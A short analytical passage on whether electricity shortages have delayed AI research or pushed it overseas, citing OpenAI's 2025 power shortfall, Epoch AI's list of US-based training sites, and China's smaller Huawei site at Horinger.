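Anthropic warned in March 2025 that developers might have to postpone research or move it overseas. None of these overviews mentions a model that a company postponed for lack of electricity, but they mainly cover buildings and megawatts, so such a delay probably wouldn't appear in them. A company short of power can train a smaller model or run fewer experiments without telling anyone. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 GW, about a fifth less than the 2.4 GW it had expected. Late power, late chips or slow construction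 could explain the shortfall.

There is better evidence on whether companies have moved projects abroad. The largest training sites have stayed in the United States, though companies may have moved smaller projects. All five of the largest planned sites on Epoch AI's list are in the United States, and the country still had most of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The federal measures of July 2025 can't explain much of this, because developers had to start work on most of the sites operating in 2026 before those measures could take effect.

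China has built power plants faster than the United States, but it does not have the largest AI data centers. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.
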